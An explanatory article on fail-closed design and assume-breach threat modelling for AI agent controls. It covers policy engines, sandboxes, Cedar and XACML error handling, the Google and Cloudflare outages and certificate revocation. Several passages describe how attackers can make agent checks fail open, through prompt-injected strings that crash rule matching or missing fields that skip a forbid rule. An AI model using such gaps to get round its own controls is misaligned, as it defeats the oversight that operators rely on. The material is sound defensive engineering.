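# Fail-closed design and assume-breach threat modelling for layered safety controls

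## What the two principles say and where they came from

Fail-closed design and assume-breach threat modelling are two principles of security engineering. A control, meaning any mechanism that limits or checks what a program does, fails closed if it refuses requests when it cannot do its job, and fails open if it lets them through. Designers who assume breach plan as though an attacker has already compromised part of the system, and ask how much harm the attacker could do from there. Engineers developed both ideas for shared computers and office networks, and now apply them to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages.

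Suppose a company lets a coding agent work on its codebase. A policy file lists the commands the agent may run, the files it may not open and the actions that need a person's approval. One day, the software that runs the agent cannot read this file at startup, perhaps because a server is down or an edit left the file malformed. The software can start the agent with no policy, fall back on a last-known-good policy (an earlier valid copy), or not start the agent at all.

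Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can fetch an organisation's policy from Anthropic's servers at startup. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, if the fetch fails, the program uses the copy it saved from the last successful fetch. That copy is probably close to the current policy, but it may lack a ban added yesterday. If the machine has never fetched the policy, the program runs without it and shows a warning in interactive sessions, although any rules the organisation installed on the machine itself still apply. An administrator who finds either outcome unacceptable can turn on a setting that makes the program fail closed by exiting instead.

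### The path of a request

An unreadable file is only one thing that can go wrong, and following a single request makes the others easier to see. Microsoft's announcement of the Agent Control Specification, an open specification for placing checks around an agent, gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. The model produces a request to use its email tool to write to a given address. The host, the ordinary program that runs the model and carries out its requests, intercepts the request before the tool runs. It then puts together a structured description of the request, with the tool's name, the address, and whatever else a rule might need, such as the user's role or the tools the agent has already used.

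The description goes to the policy engine, which reads the policy and returns a decision. Under the specification, the decision can be allow, warn, deny or escalate. Here the address is external, so the engine returns "deny" and the host does not send the email. The host is the enforcement point, the component that carries out the decision.

Each check is independent, so the engine can consider the agent's earlier actions only if the host includes them in the description. Those actions can matter a good deal. In Microsoft's example, an access token for Slack, the workplace chat service, is harmless while the agent is posting a meeting summary, but the same token is risky once the agent has read a confidential document.

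The engine and the enforcement point are also separate pieces of software, and the exchange between them can fail if the engine crashes or takes too long, or if the description arrives malformed. The enforcement point then has a request waiting but no decision to carry out, much like the coding agent with no policy file.

### The layers around an agent

A policy engine is usually one of several layers, or controls that guard the same thing. The first is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to turn down harmful requests. Organisations add standing instructions in a system prompt. Neither guarantees how the model will behave. Microsoft points out that a system prompt sits in the same stream of text as the user's messages and the documents the agent retrieves. An attacker may have written some of that text, which makes it possible to carry out prompt injection, where an agent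 follows instructions hidden in content it reads.

Classifiers, separate models that review text or proposed actions, come next. They can catch a suspicious instruction, but they often receive the text in isolation, with no information about which tool is about to run. Permission rules are more mechanical. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the documentation for administrators of the Codex coding agent, gives one example rule that forbids the command for deleting files and another that requires approval before the agent commits or publishes code. If several rules cover the same command, the most restrictive one applies.

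The remaining layers depend much less on judging the agent's intentions. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits which files and networks a program can reach. Codex's sandbox can restrict the agent to reading files, or let it write only in its own workspace, with the network switched off. Limited credentials restrict what the agent can do through outside services, whatever happens on the machine where it runs. Monitoring records the agent's actions, but it prevents harm only if a person or another program responds in time.

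The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends overlapping layers of this kind so that no single failure compromises the whole system. It also advises organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests that the agencies do not expect the layers to be enough for riskier or more sensitive ones.

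### Default deny, fail closed and "fail-safe"

Failing closed means refusing an action when the control itself has failed. It is easy to confuse with default deny, which means refusing any action that no rule allows while the control is working normally. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes a plain version of default deny in Multics, a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Every unit of stored data carried a list of the users who could open it. When a program tried to open one, the system compared the name of the program's user with the list and refused if it found no match. A system that fails closed would also refuse if it could not read the list or if the code that does the comparison crashed.

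A system can deny by default without failing closed, or the reverse. A policy engine may refuse every action that is not on its list of permitted actions, but if the engine crashes and the enforcement point lets unanswered requests through, the list gives no protection. A control that works from a list of banned commands will let through any command not on the list, but it may still halt the agent whenever it cannot load the list.

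The older term "fail-safe" adds to the confusion, because what counts as safe depends on what one is protecting. An electric lock on a stairwell door must release when the power fails, since people may be trying to escape a fire. A bank vault's lock must stay shut, or a thief could open the vault by cutting the power. Lock makers call the first design fail-safe and the second fail-secure, but writers on computer security have often used "fail-safe" for the vault's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate uses it in another sense, for an agent that stops when uncertain and refers the matter to a human reviewer. "Fail closed" and "fail open" are clearer because they describe only whether the request gets through, not whether that result is safe.

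A design can also combine failing closed and failing open. Many locks that stay shut in a power cut still open by hand from the inside, so they fail closed for people coming in and open for people going out.

### Where the ideas came from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the first principle its best-known form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper with eight design principles for protecting shared computers. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the page that lists them for a university course on computer security. One of the eight, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They said such credits were uncertain because many of the ideas had spread by word of mouth or internal memorandum. When an idea came from another field, they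 named the person who first saw its use in computing. Saltzer's 1974 paper on Multics had stated the principle in almost the same words without naming Glaser.

Their argument for it is about which mistakes people notice. Suppose an administrator keeps a list of the people who may open a file and leaves someone off. The system turns that person away, the person complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may not open the file, anyone wrongly left off can open it and has no reason to complain, so the mistake may never come to light in normal use. A mechanism that works by granting permission therefore tends to fail by refusing access, which someone will detect quickly, while one that works by exclusion tends to fail by allowing it.

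The argument works for omissions, but it does not cover every mistake. An entry in a list of permissions that admits too many people is as easy to miss as a name left off a list of bans. A refusal is also noticed quickly only if it inconveniences somebody who can report it. Multics itself departed from the principle in one respect, by letting an owner admit everyone on a project and then bar one member by name. Saltzer acknowledged the violation in a footnote and said that the designers had allowed it to avoid the clumsiness of listing all the other members.

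Read strictly, "fail-safe defaults" means denying access by default. Fail-closed design extends the reasoning to faults that occur while the system is running. For example, Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design record for an agent policy engine, has the engine deny an action on any evaluation error, partly because wrongful grants, unlike wrongful denials, go unnoticed. Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, is closer to the case of the unreadable policy file. It requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. An agent that starts taking actions before its policy has loaded breaks that rule. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone's authority may have changed in the meantime, and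 relying on a last-known-good policy has the same weakness.

Assume breach has roots in the same paper. Least privilege means giving each program or user only the permissions its job needs, and Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when a privilege may have been misused. They reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to obtain information they weren't authorized to see. They also recommended separation of privilege wherever it was feasible. If a lock needs two keys, with different people or programs responsible for each, a single deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. They credited R. Needham with pointing out the idea's relevance to computers in 1973.

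Later writers started from the assumption that an attack will succeed. Debora Plunkett, who headed the National Security Agency (NSA) directorate that protects national security information and networks, spoke at a cyber security forum on 16 December 2010, as the US government dealt with WikiLeaks' release of its diplomatic cables. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," she said, as Fox News reported. She added that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed, and that the government could not trust components that an intruder might already have violated. This position was already old, although people often quote her remark as a turning point. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told eWeek that the NSA distrusted any hardware or software that it had not built and protected against tampering. Since the agency also had to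 use commercial products, it could not trust its own environments either.

In 2020 the assumption became the basis of a detailed architecture. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organisations to act as if an attacker were already on the internal network. The older approach was to defend the perimeter, but an attacker who got through could then move about freely. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone who has passed through the one security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoints closer to each thing worth protecting. The system checks who is making a request and the condition of the device, even when the request comes from inside the company's network, and grants the least access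 that the task requires.

As in the email example, the architecture separates the policy engine, which decides, from the enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection. Rose and colleagues trace the approach to earlier work at the US Department of Defense and the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network perimeters. John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

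### How the principles fit together

For an agent, assuming a breach means considering everything its permissions allow, not only its intended purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that has broad write access to the file system so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

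Fail-closed design does not help here, since no control has malfunctioned. A designer who assumed a breach would have worked out what an attacker could do with the agent's write access, including deleting the logs. The worst reachable outcome is the most harmful result that a set of permissions can produce, directly or through further steps. The blast radius is the harm that is still possible after counting every enforced limit. The designer can reduce the blast radius by removing the agent's write access to logs, as the guidance recommends, and that limit holds even if someone fools the agent.

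Fail-closed design determines what a layer does when it breaks, and assume-breach threat modelling examines what an attacker can still do after defeating a layer. These failures differ partly in how easy they are to detect. A broken control often leaves a sign, such as an error, a timeout or a missing file, that other software can respond to by refusing the action. A control that an attacker has fooled returns "allow" as it normally would, so other software has no sign of failure to respond to.

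Each principle also depends on the other. An estimate of the blast radius assumes that the sandbox and the limited credentials work. If the sandbox fails to start and the agent runs without it, the estimate is wrong, and the designer may not find out until the agent has done something the sandbox would have stopped. A designer who relies on a limit to contain a breach therefore has to know what happens when that limit fails.

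## The case for denying access when a control fails

Letting requests through when a control fails may seem harmless if failures are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the policy engine fails on one request in 1,000. If the two events are unrelated, an engine that fails open lets through about one harmful request for every ten million requests it receives.

The case for denying access is stronger when an attacker can cause the failure. This is the central argument in Microsoft's April 2026 design record for the policy engine in its agent governance toolkit. An attacker who can put malformed data into a request, or use up the engine's memory or processor time, can produce an error on demand. If the engine allows actions when it hits an error, the attacker can trigger one with every harmful request, and the control will stop none of them.

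Agents are especially exposed to this because the model writes part of the description the engine reads. In the email example, the model writes both the address and the text, and an outsider can gain some influence over them through prompt injection. An attacker who finds a string that crashes a rule's pattern-matching code only has to get the model to include it.

Attackers were forcing controls to fail open long before AI agents existed. MITRE's *CWE-636*, the entry for "failing open" in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives the example of a network switch. The switch keeps a table of connected devices so that it can send each message only to the right one. When the table overflows, some switches start broadcasting every message to every device. An attacker can flood the switch with false addresses until this happens, and then read other people's traffic. According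 to MITRE, designers usually introduce this weakness because they want the product to keep working, which reduces administration and support costs.

When a control fails open, an attacker can sometimes gain access just by waiting for a failure. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, includes a 2026 flaw in Craft CMS, a program for running websites. When Craft could not connect to its database, it behaved as if it had not been installed yet and opened some of its installation functions to anonymous visitors. An attacker who had already collected the right session data could use these functions to read passwords and keys. The flaw gave the attacker no way to cause the outage, but database outages also happen without an attacker.

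The second argument for failing closed is that some actions cannot be undone. If a control wrongly blocks an email, the agent can usually send it once someone has repaired the control, but nobody can recall an email that the control wrongly let out. Deleting the only copy of a file and publishing a password are also irreversible. The argument is weaker when delay can do permanent harm too, for example if the agent was about to shut out an intruder, and it has little force for reading a public web page.

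Microsoft's rule applies equally to errors in matching a rule, evaluating a condition or consulting an outside service, and no setting can make the engine fail open. The engine marks each such denial as an error in the audit log and saves the details for whoever has to fix the problem. Microsoft accepts that an invalid pattern or a misconfigured service will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. In return, operators know that "allow" means the engine evaluated the rules, though they still have to make sure the rules are right.

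### Ways for a decision to go missing

An error inside the engine is only one reason an enforcement point may have no valid decision to carry out. The table lists the main reasons and what failing closed requires in each case.

| What goes wrong | What failing closed requires |
|---|---|
| The policy is missing at startup | Do not start the agent, or start it without any tools |
| The policy is unreadable | Do the same at startup; reject a faulty update and report it |
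| The policy is empty | Treat the empty file as a fault, even though it loaded correctly |
| The policy is out of date | Refuse actions once the copy passes a fixed age |
| The engine does not answer in time | Set a deadline and count silence as a refusal |
| The engine crashes | Refuse actions until it is running again |
| The request lacks a fact that the rules need | Refuse instead of guessing the fact |
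| The action is unknown | Refuse any tool or operation that the policy does not cover |
| A model acting as judge gives an unreadable reply | Accept only an explicit approval in the expected format |

A missing or unreadable policy is the easiest case to handle, because the program can check for it before the agent does anything. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reads its policy files when a developer sets up the control and immediately raises an error if the syntax is invalid. MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry, filed under CWE-636, for programs that carry on after failing to initialise.

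An empty policy is easier to miss than an unreadable one, because the program reads it without an error. An empty list of permitted actions blocks everything, but an empty list of bans allows everything, and code that checks only for errors will accept it.

An engine with an outdated policy works normally and returns decisions that look valid. If a policy update fails validation, Strands Agents keeps its previous policies and raises an error to alert the calling program. A strict design would let this last-known-good copy expire.

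The facts behind a decision can also be out of date. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against the events that may have influenced it. FORGE decides only after the policy engine has received the record of all those events. Otherwise, the engine might approve an email before receiving the record that the agent had just read a secret file.

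Policy engines stop responding for ordinary reasons. Styra's *Fail open mitigation*, a troubleshooting guide for the widely used Open Policy Agent engine, lists too little processor time, bugs that crash the engine repeatedly, and rules so inefficient that the engine can't respond in time. An attacker may be able to cause some of these conditions, for example by sending requests that take a long time to evaluate.

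Missing information can be just as useful to an attacker. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can operate through chat services such as Mattermost. GCVE records that some versions could process a Mattermost message without applying the direct-message policy if the message did not include its channel type. An attacker could therefore avoid the check by omitting the channel type. Strands Agents handles a similar gap by refusing all tool calls if it cannot identify the user making the request.

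Replies from a model need particular care because they can be malformed in many ways. If a program blocks an action only when a model's safety check returns the word "unsafe", an empty or truncated reply counts as approval. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteBR, a program that directs customer requests at a financial institution and fails closed instead. If the model's output does not fit the required format, RouteBR prompts it once to put the same choice into valid form. If that also fails, RouteBR takes no action. The program does not let the model change its choice at this stage, since the model could otherwise keep trying until it produced one that the policy allowed.

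### An error handler that grants permission

A program can fail open even when the engine has correctly refused the request. In many programming languages, a function can report a refusal by raising an error, which interrupts the program until other code handles it. The following pseudocode shows what can happen if that code handles every error the same way.

```
function run_tool(request):
    try:
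        check_policy(request)    # raises an error if the policy says no
    catch any error:
        log("policy check failed")
    execute(request)
```

The programmer probably wanted to stop a faulty policy check from crashing the agent. But the handler also catches the error that means "refused". It logs the error and the program goes on to carry out the action, so the check never blocks a request. Tests with permitted requests would not reveal the mistake, because those requests are supposed to go through.

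The corrected version starts from a refusal and changes it only if the engine returns an explicit approval.

```
function run_tool(request):
    decision = DENY
    try:
        decision = engine.evaluate(request, deadline = 2 seconds)
    catch any error:
        log("policy check failed")
        decision = DENY

    if decision == ALLOW:
        return execute(request)
    else:
        return "refused"
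```

This version still catches every error, but now every error leads to a refusal. The test at the end also matters, because if the program checked only for "deny" and otherwise went ahead, an empty or misspelled decision would let the request through. A real system with other valid results, such as referring the request to a person, would need a separate branch for each.

The function protects nothing if the agent can reach its tools by another route, and it cannot refuse anything if the whole program crashes. The tools must therefore be unreachable without it. Cao and colleagues build RouteBR this way. The part of the program that talks to the model has no connection to the customer services, and a request can reach those services only after passing all the checks.

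In 2025, the OWASP foundation added a category for mistakes like this to its well-known list of the ten main security risks in web applications. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* describes the category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", as covering applications that fail to prevent an unusual situation, fail to notice it, or respond badly. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* reports that the recommended remedies include failing closed.

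OWASP's new A10:2025 category is poor evidence of how often controls fail open, because it also covers many other weaknesses. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, including CWE-636 (failing open), handlers that catch every kind of error, errors that the program never checks for, conditional code with no default case, division by zero, and error messages that reveal sensitive information.

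GCVE lists 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-636 itself, but that count is only a rough guide. One entry is a duplicate that its publisher has withdrawn. Another is for an attack that crashes HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, by exhausting its memory, with no mention of the crash giving anyone access. The count probably also leaves out many real cases. MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report design faults publicly because such faults are hard to fix.

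### How policy engines treat errors

In the cases so far, an error affected the whole decision. But an engine may have hundreds of rules, and often only one of them breaks. The engine then has to combine that rule's error with the valid results of the others, and widely used systems differ in how they do this.

XACML, an access-control standard from OASIS, reports errors separately from denials. A rule or policy can produce one of four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, the last of which means that the engine could not work out the answer. A combining algorithm then turns the individual results into one. Under "deny-overrides", any Deny makes the combined result Deny. If no rule returns Deny, but one that might have done so hits an error while another permits the request, the combined result is Indeterminate.

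The standard describes two types of enforcement point that would handle this result differently. A deny-biased one allows a request only on Permit, so it would refuse an Indeterminate request, while a permit-biased one refuses only on Deny, so it would allow the request. Another combining algorithm, "permit-unless-deny", never returns Indeterminate. It returns Permit unless some rule produces a Deny, so a broken prohibition has no effect. Whether an XACML system fails closed therefore depends on both the policy and the enforcement point, which different people may have set up.

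Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets administrators choose whether to block a request when the program that checks it can't be reached or fails to respond properly. Its central server can send requests to create or change something to an admission webhook, a separate program that approves or rejects them. According to *Dynamic Admission Control*, in the Kubernetes 1.35 documentation, the failurePolicy setting determines what happens if the call to the webhook fails. "Fail", the default, rejects the request, while "Ignore" lets it continue. The server waits ten seconds for an answer unless the administrator sets a different limit, between one and thirty seconds.

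The setting can vary by request. In one of the documentation's examples, one webhook uses "Ignore" for most changes, and a second uses "Fail" for changes to access rules. The server also counts rejections caused by errors separately from ordinary refusals, so administrators can tell whether a webhook is failing or refusing requests as designed.

Even "Fail" applies only when the server tries to call the webhook, and the server sends the webhook only the requests an administrator has specified. Kubernetes once offered two interfaces for creating a deployment, which is a standard way of running a program. By default, a webhook registered for the older interface also received requests made through the newer one. Kubernetes removed the older interface in version 1.16, and a webhook registered only for that interface no longer receives requests to create deployments. The failure policy doesn't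 apply to these requests because the server never tries to call the webhook.

Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon also offers in a service, has two kinds of policy, "permit" and "forbid". Its engine allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, so Cedar denies by default. If a policy produces an error, however, the engine ignores that policy when making its decision and names it in the diagnostic information returned with the decision.

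The effect of skipping a policy depends on which kind it is. Without a broken permit policy, the engine can only allow fewer requests. Without a broken forbid policy, it can allow a request that the author meant to prohibit. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) works through a case of the second kind, which comes down to two rules:

```
permit  anyone to connect to any endpoint
forbid  anyone to connect to the admin endpoint
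        unless via_admin_network is true
```

An endpoint here is an address that users can connect to, and the forbid rule should keep people away from the admin endpoint unless they are on the administrators' own network. In this example, the application sets `via_admin_network` to true for connections from that network. For all other connections, it leaves the value out instead of setting it to false. A request for the admin endpoint can then have these results:

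| `via_admin_network` | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| False | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| Missing | Applies | Produces an error, and Cedar skips it | Allow |

Since the application never sends "false", the forbid rule never stops anyone. People outside the network can reach the admin endpoint, and the only trace is an error in the diagnostics. XACML's deny-overrides algorithm would return Indeterminate for comparable rules, and a deny-biased enforcement point would refuse the connection. Kubernetes' "Fail" setting would not help if a webhook returned Cedar's decision, because the webhook would answer on time with a valid approval.

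Cedar's developers considered denying every request for which any policy produces an error. They rejected the idea because an application that worked well with 100 policies might start refusing everything when somebody added a faulty 101st. Skipping the policy that produced the error is still Cedar's only way of handling errors, according to a comment in the source code of version 4.11.0. An application can apply a stricter rule itself by reading the diagnostics and refusing the request if they contain an error.

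A better remedy is to prevent the error. The author can make the forbid rule check whether `via_admin_network` is present before reading it, or the application can always send a value. Cedar also has a validator that compares policies with a schema, which describes the data the application will supply. If the schema marks the value as optional, the validator warns the author about any rule that reads it without checking for it first. Cedar's developers have proved the validation algorithm correct using the proof-checking language Lean. A policy that passes will not produce an error as long as the application's data matches the schema.

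Software built on or alongside Cedar has moved towards the stricter rule. Strands Agents uses Cedar to check an agent's tool calls, and denies a call whenever Cedar reports an evaluation error, whatever the developer's settings. Developers can choose how it handles errors in their own code for identifying users or adding facts to a request. By default, it passes such an error to the calling program, which is safe only if that program has no handler like the faulty one above. It can also be set to deny the call or let it proceed. Cerbos, which makes another policy engine, added a strict mode in version 0.55.0 that turns errors in a rule's conditions into denials. Without that mode, the engine silently skips them.

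Strict error handling does not help when a control fails without raising an error. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that treats any fact it cannot derive as false. One of Palumbo and colleagues' rules denies an external message if it depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. If nobody has labelled the data as sensitive, the rule does not apply, and the engine reports nothing unusual. Another of their rules denies a protected operation unless the record contains an approval, so a missing fact leads to a refusal. Policy writers can get some of the benefit of failing closed by using rules of this second kind for dangerous actions.

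### Failing closed without default deny

FORGE also treats the default as a separate choice. If no rule allows or denies an action, it applies the default the organisation has selected. RouteBR fails closed even though its last rule allows everything that earlier rules have not stopped.

RouteBR handles a request in two stages. A model first proposes one of five kinds of service and, if needed, an object, such as a particular investment fund. Ordinary code then goes through a list of rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches. A rule might stop the request because the customer has not proved their identity or because the service is down. Depending on the rule, RouteBR asks for clarification, postpones the request, hands it to a person or rejects it. The last rule has no conditions and returns "allow".

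That final "allow" is an explicit decision. If it is missing and no other rule matches, RouteBR raises an error instead of treating the lack of a prohibition as permission. It also rejects an empty list of rules. Developers can choose what happens after a persistent fault, but RouteBR will not start if they choose to let the request through. If a rule blocks the model's first choice of service, RouteBR does not try the second.

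RouteBR's default "allow" is safer than it sounds because the system offers only five kinds of service and rejects requests for any other kind before applying its rules. It also checks that the object is on a list of registered objects. A coding agent that can run any command has no such list to make a default "allow" safe.

Cao and colleagues tested RouteBR on synthetic scenarios based on real customer requests. They compared it with a model that received the same rules in its prompt and made the whole decision itself, and with a model that received no rules. Of the 166 requests that should have been stopped, RouteBR let none through, the model with the rules let through one, and the model without them let through 127. RouteBR also wrongly blocked one of 114 legitimate requests, while each of the two models wrongly blocked two.

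The results do not show a clear advantage for enforcing the rules in code. RouteBR produced exactly the right outcome in 97.5% of the 200 main scenarios, compared with 95.5% for the model with the rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested 40 pairs of scenarios in which the request was the same and only one fact about the situation differed. The model with the rules got both scenarios right in all 40 pairs, and RouteBR did so in 37. In the other three, RouteBR applied the rules correctly, but the model had proposed the wrong service.

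The experiments also barely tested how RouteBR handles faults. None of the 1,000 runs in the main experiments needed a repaired reply or ended in the fallback response. In a separate comparison of six models, one of 960 runs ended in the fallback response. The evidence that RouteBR fails closed comes mainly from its design and from ten small software tests, some of which deliberately feed it invalid output. The scenarios were based on ordinary customer requests, so they did not test what happens when an attacker tries to cause errors.

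## The case for keeping a system running when a control fails

If every request has to pass through a control, a fault in that control can stop every request. People who run large services therefore see a control that fails closed as a hazard in its own right. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted the safety filter that Google uses for all its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's incident report, customers' requests to every Gemini model on Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, failed more often for 1 hour and 58 minutes as a result.

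Supporters of failing open also argue that people will look for a way around a control that stops their work. An administrator who switches the control off to end an outage may never switch it back on, so it gives no protection even when it would have worked. Too many approval prompts can have a similar effect, since people start accepting them without reading them. On this view, a control that occasionally lets a request through unchecked may prevent more harm over its lifetime than a stricter one that people remove.

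### Two outages

Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota, crashed worldwide on 12 June 2025. Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the crash to a quota check, added two weeks earlier, that could not handle a missing value. Google had released the check region by region without trouble only because no policy had yet triggered its code.

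At about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy record with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control read the record, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had finished rolling out a switch that turned off the faulty check. Most regions then began to recover. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

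In its first summary, Google reported that the whole incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Drive and other office services. Virtual machines that were already running kept working. GitLab, which runs a service for software developers on Google's cloud, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025). Google's public status page was also down, so its first notice came about an hour late.

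Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks. Failing open is easy to defend for a quota check, since at worst some customers use more than their share for a while. It would be much harder to defend for the check on who is making the request, and Google did not distinguish between the two in its promise.

Cloudflare, whose network filters and delivers traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explained that day that a change to database permissions had caused duplicate entries in the file. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates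 pushed it past the limit of 200 built into the software that handles traffic, and that software crashed.

The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. The database was only partly updated, so each rebuild of the file could produce a good version or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which hid the cause for a while, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers had replaced the file with an earlier version, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic.

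Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash. Without usable scores, it gave every request a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots turned away real visitors. A program that keeps running can therefore still refuse legitimate requests, depending on the value it substitutes for the missing one. Cloudflare's product for controlling access to private applications failed closed. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, and none of them reached an application without authenticating.

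In both outages, a program crashed on data it could not handle, and the requests that depended on it failed too. Engineers had not chosen to fail closed. The outages are good evidence that a control can be a single point of failure, but weaker evidence against refusing requests on purpose, since a deliberate design could have refused only those that needed the broken check.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for 28% of its web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the change that caused it as trading reliability for security, because Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. Cloudflare (2025) said afterwards that it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" so that, if a configuration file was corrupt, the software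 would return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. It said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

Controls also hindered the repairs. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that followed, says that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both outages. Customers had a similar problem in November, when Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, was down. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, so anyone not already logged in could not change their settings.

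Some customers escaped the November outage by moving their sites off Cloudflare, which also meant going without its firewall. Supporters of failing open predict that people will drop a protection altogether when its provider has an outage, as these customers did. Running without the firewall also carried a risk, and Aaron Turner of IANS Research, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), thought many of them should check their logs for attacks from those hours.

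### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers have faced the same choice for much longer, with attackers as the main concern. A secure website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. A browser can check for revocation by querying the authority's server, but sometimes it gets no response. Hard-fail means rejecting the certificate in that case, and soft-fail means accepting it.

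In *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, sent his browsers' traffic through a program that answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox only removed a mark that it normally showed for higher-grade certificates, and Chrome on Windows and Mac displayed a warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

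Browser makers had practical reasons to accept a certificate when they couldn't reach the authority's server to check whether it had been revoked. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks that server until the guest signs in, but the sign-in page has its own certificate to check. If browsers insisted on an answer, a six-hour fault at one large authority would make much of the secure web unreachable, and Langley thought websites might then hesitate to use encryption. Attackers would also have a reason to force the authorities' servers offline.

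Certificate revocation checks are meant to stop an attacker who is impersonating a website. That attacker must already be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and so can usually block the check as well. Langley's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) compares soft-fail, where the browser proceeds if the check gets no response, to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash". Langley wrote that it works 99% of the time, but only when nobody needs it. The checks were also slow, with a median time of about 300 milliseconds, and revealed to the certificate authority which sites a person was visiting.

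Kirk Hall defended soft-fail in a 2017 exchange on an industry mailing list. He argued that users would gain a great deal from the 90% of queries that browsers got answered in time, even if the other 10% failed. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied with Langley's comparison of soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Hall's figure describes ordinary network trouble, which affects honest and dishonest connections alike, but an attacker who controls the victim's connection can make sure that the query goes unanswered.

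Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) argues against soft-fail checks but makes an exception for signed programs that arrive by email. An attacker who can email someone usually can't interfere with that person's connection to the certificate authority, so a check that fails open still makes the attack much harder.

### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

A simple rule covers both kinds of case. Let q be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm it would do, and D the cost of refusing a harmless request. Letting the request through has an expected cost of q × H, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × D. The control should therefore deny the request when

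q × H > (1 − q) × D, which is the same as q > D / (H + D).

If a wrongful refusal costs $5 and a harmful request does $50,000 of damage, the threshold for refusing a request is a 5 / 50,005 chance that it is harmful, or about 1 in 10,000. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful and that the policy engine fails on one request in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to whether the request is harmful. A request that arrives when the engine fails is then no more likely to be harmful than any other. Letting it through costs 50 cents on average and refusing it costs about $5, so the engine should fail open.

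The answer changes if an attacker can cause the failure, because q must be the probability that a request is harmful given that the engine has failed on it. Out of 100 million requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the engine fails by accident on about 100,000 of the harmless ones. The table adds the harmful requests on which it also fails.

| Harmful requests whose sender triggers the failure | Harmful requests that meet a broken engine | q after a failure | Cheaper choice |
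|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 1,000 | About 1 | 1 in 100,000 | Allow |
| 100 of the 1,000 | About 101 | 1 in 1,000 | Deny |
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Deny |

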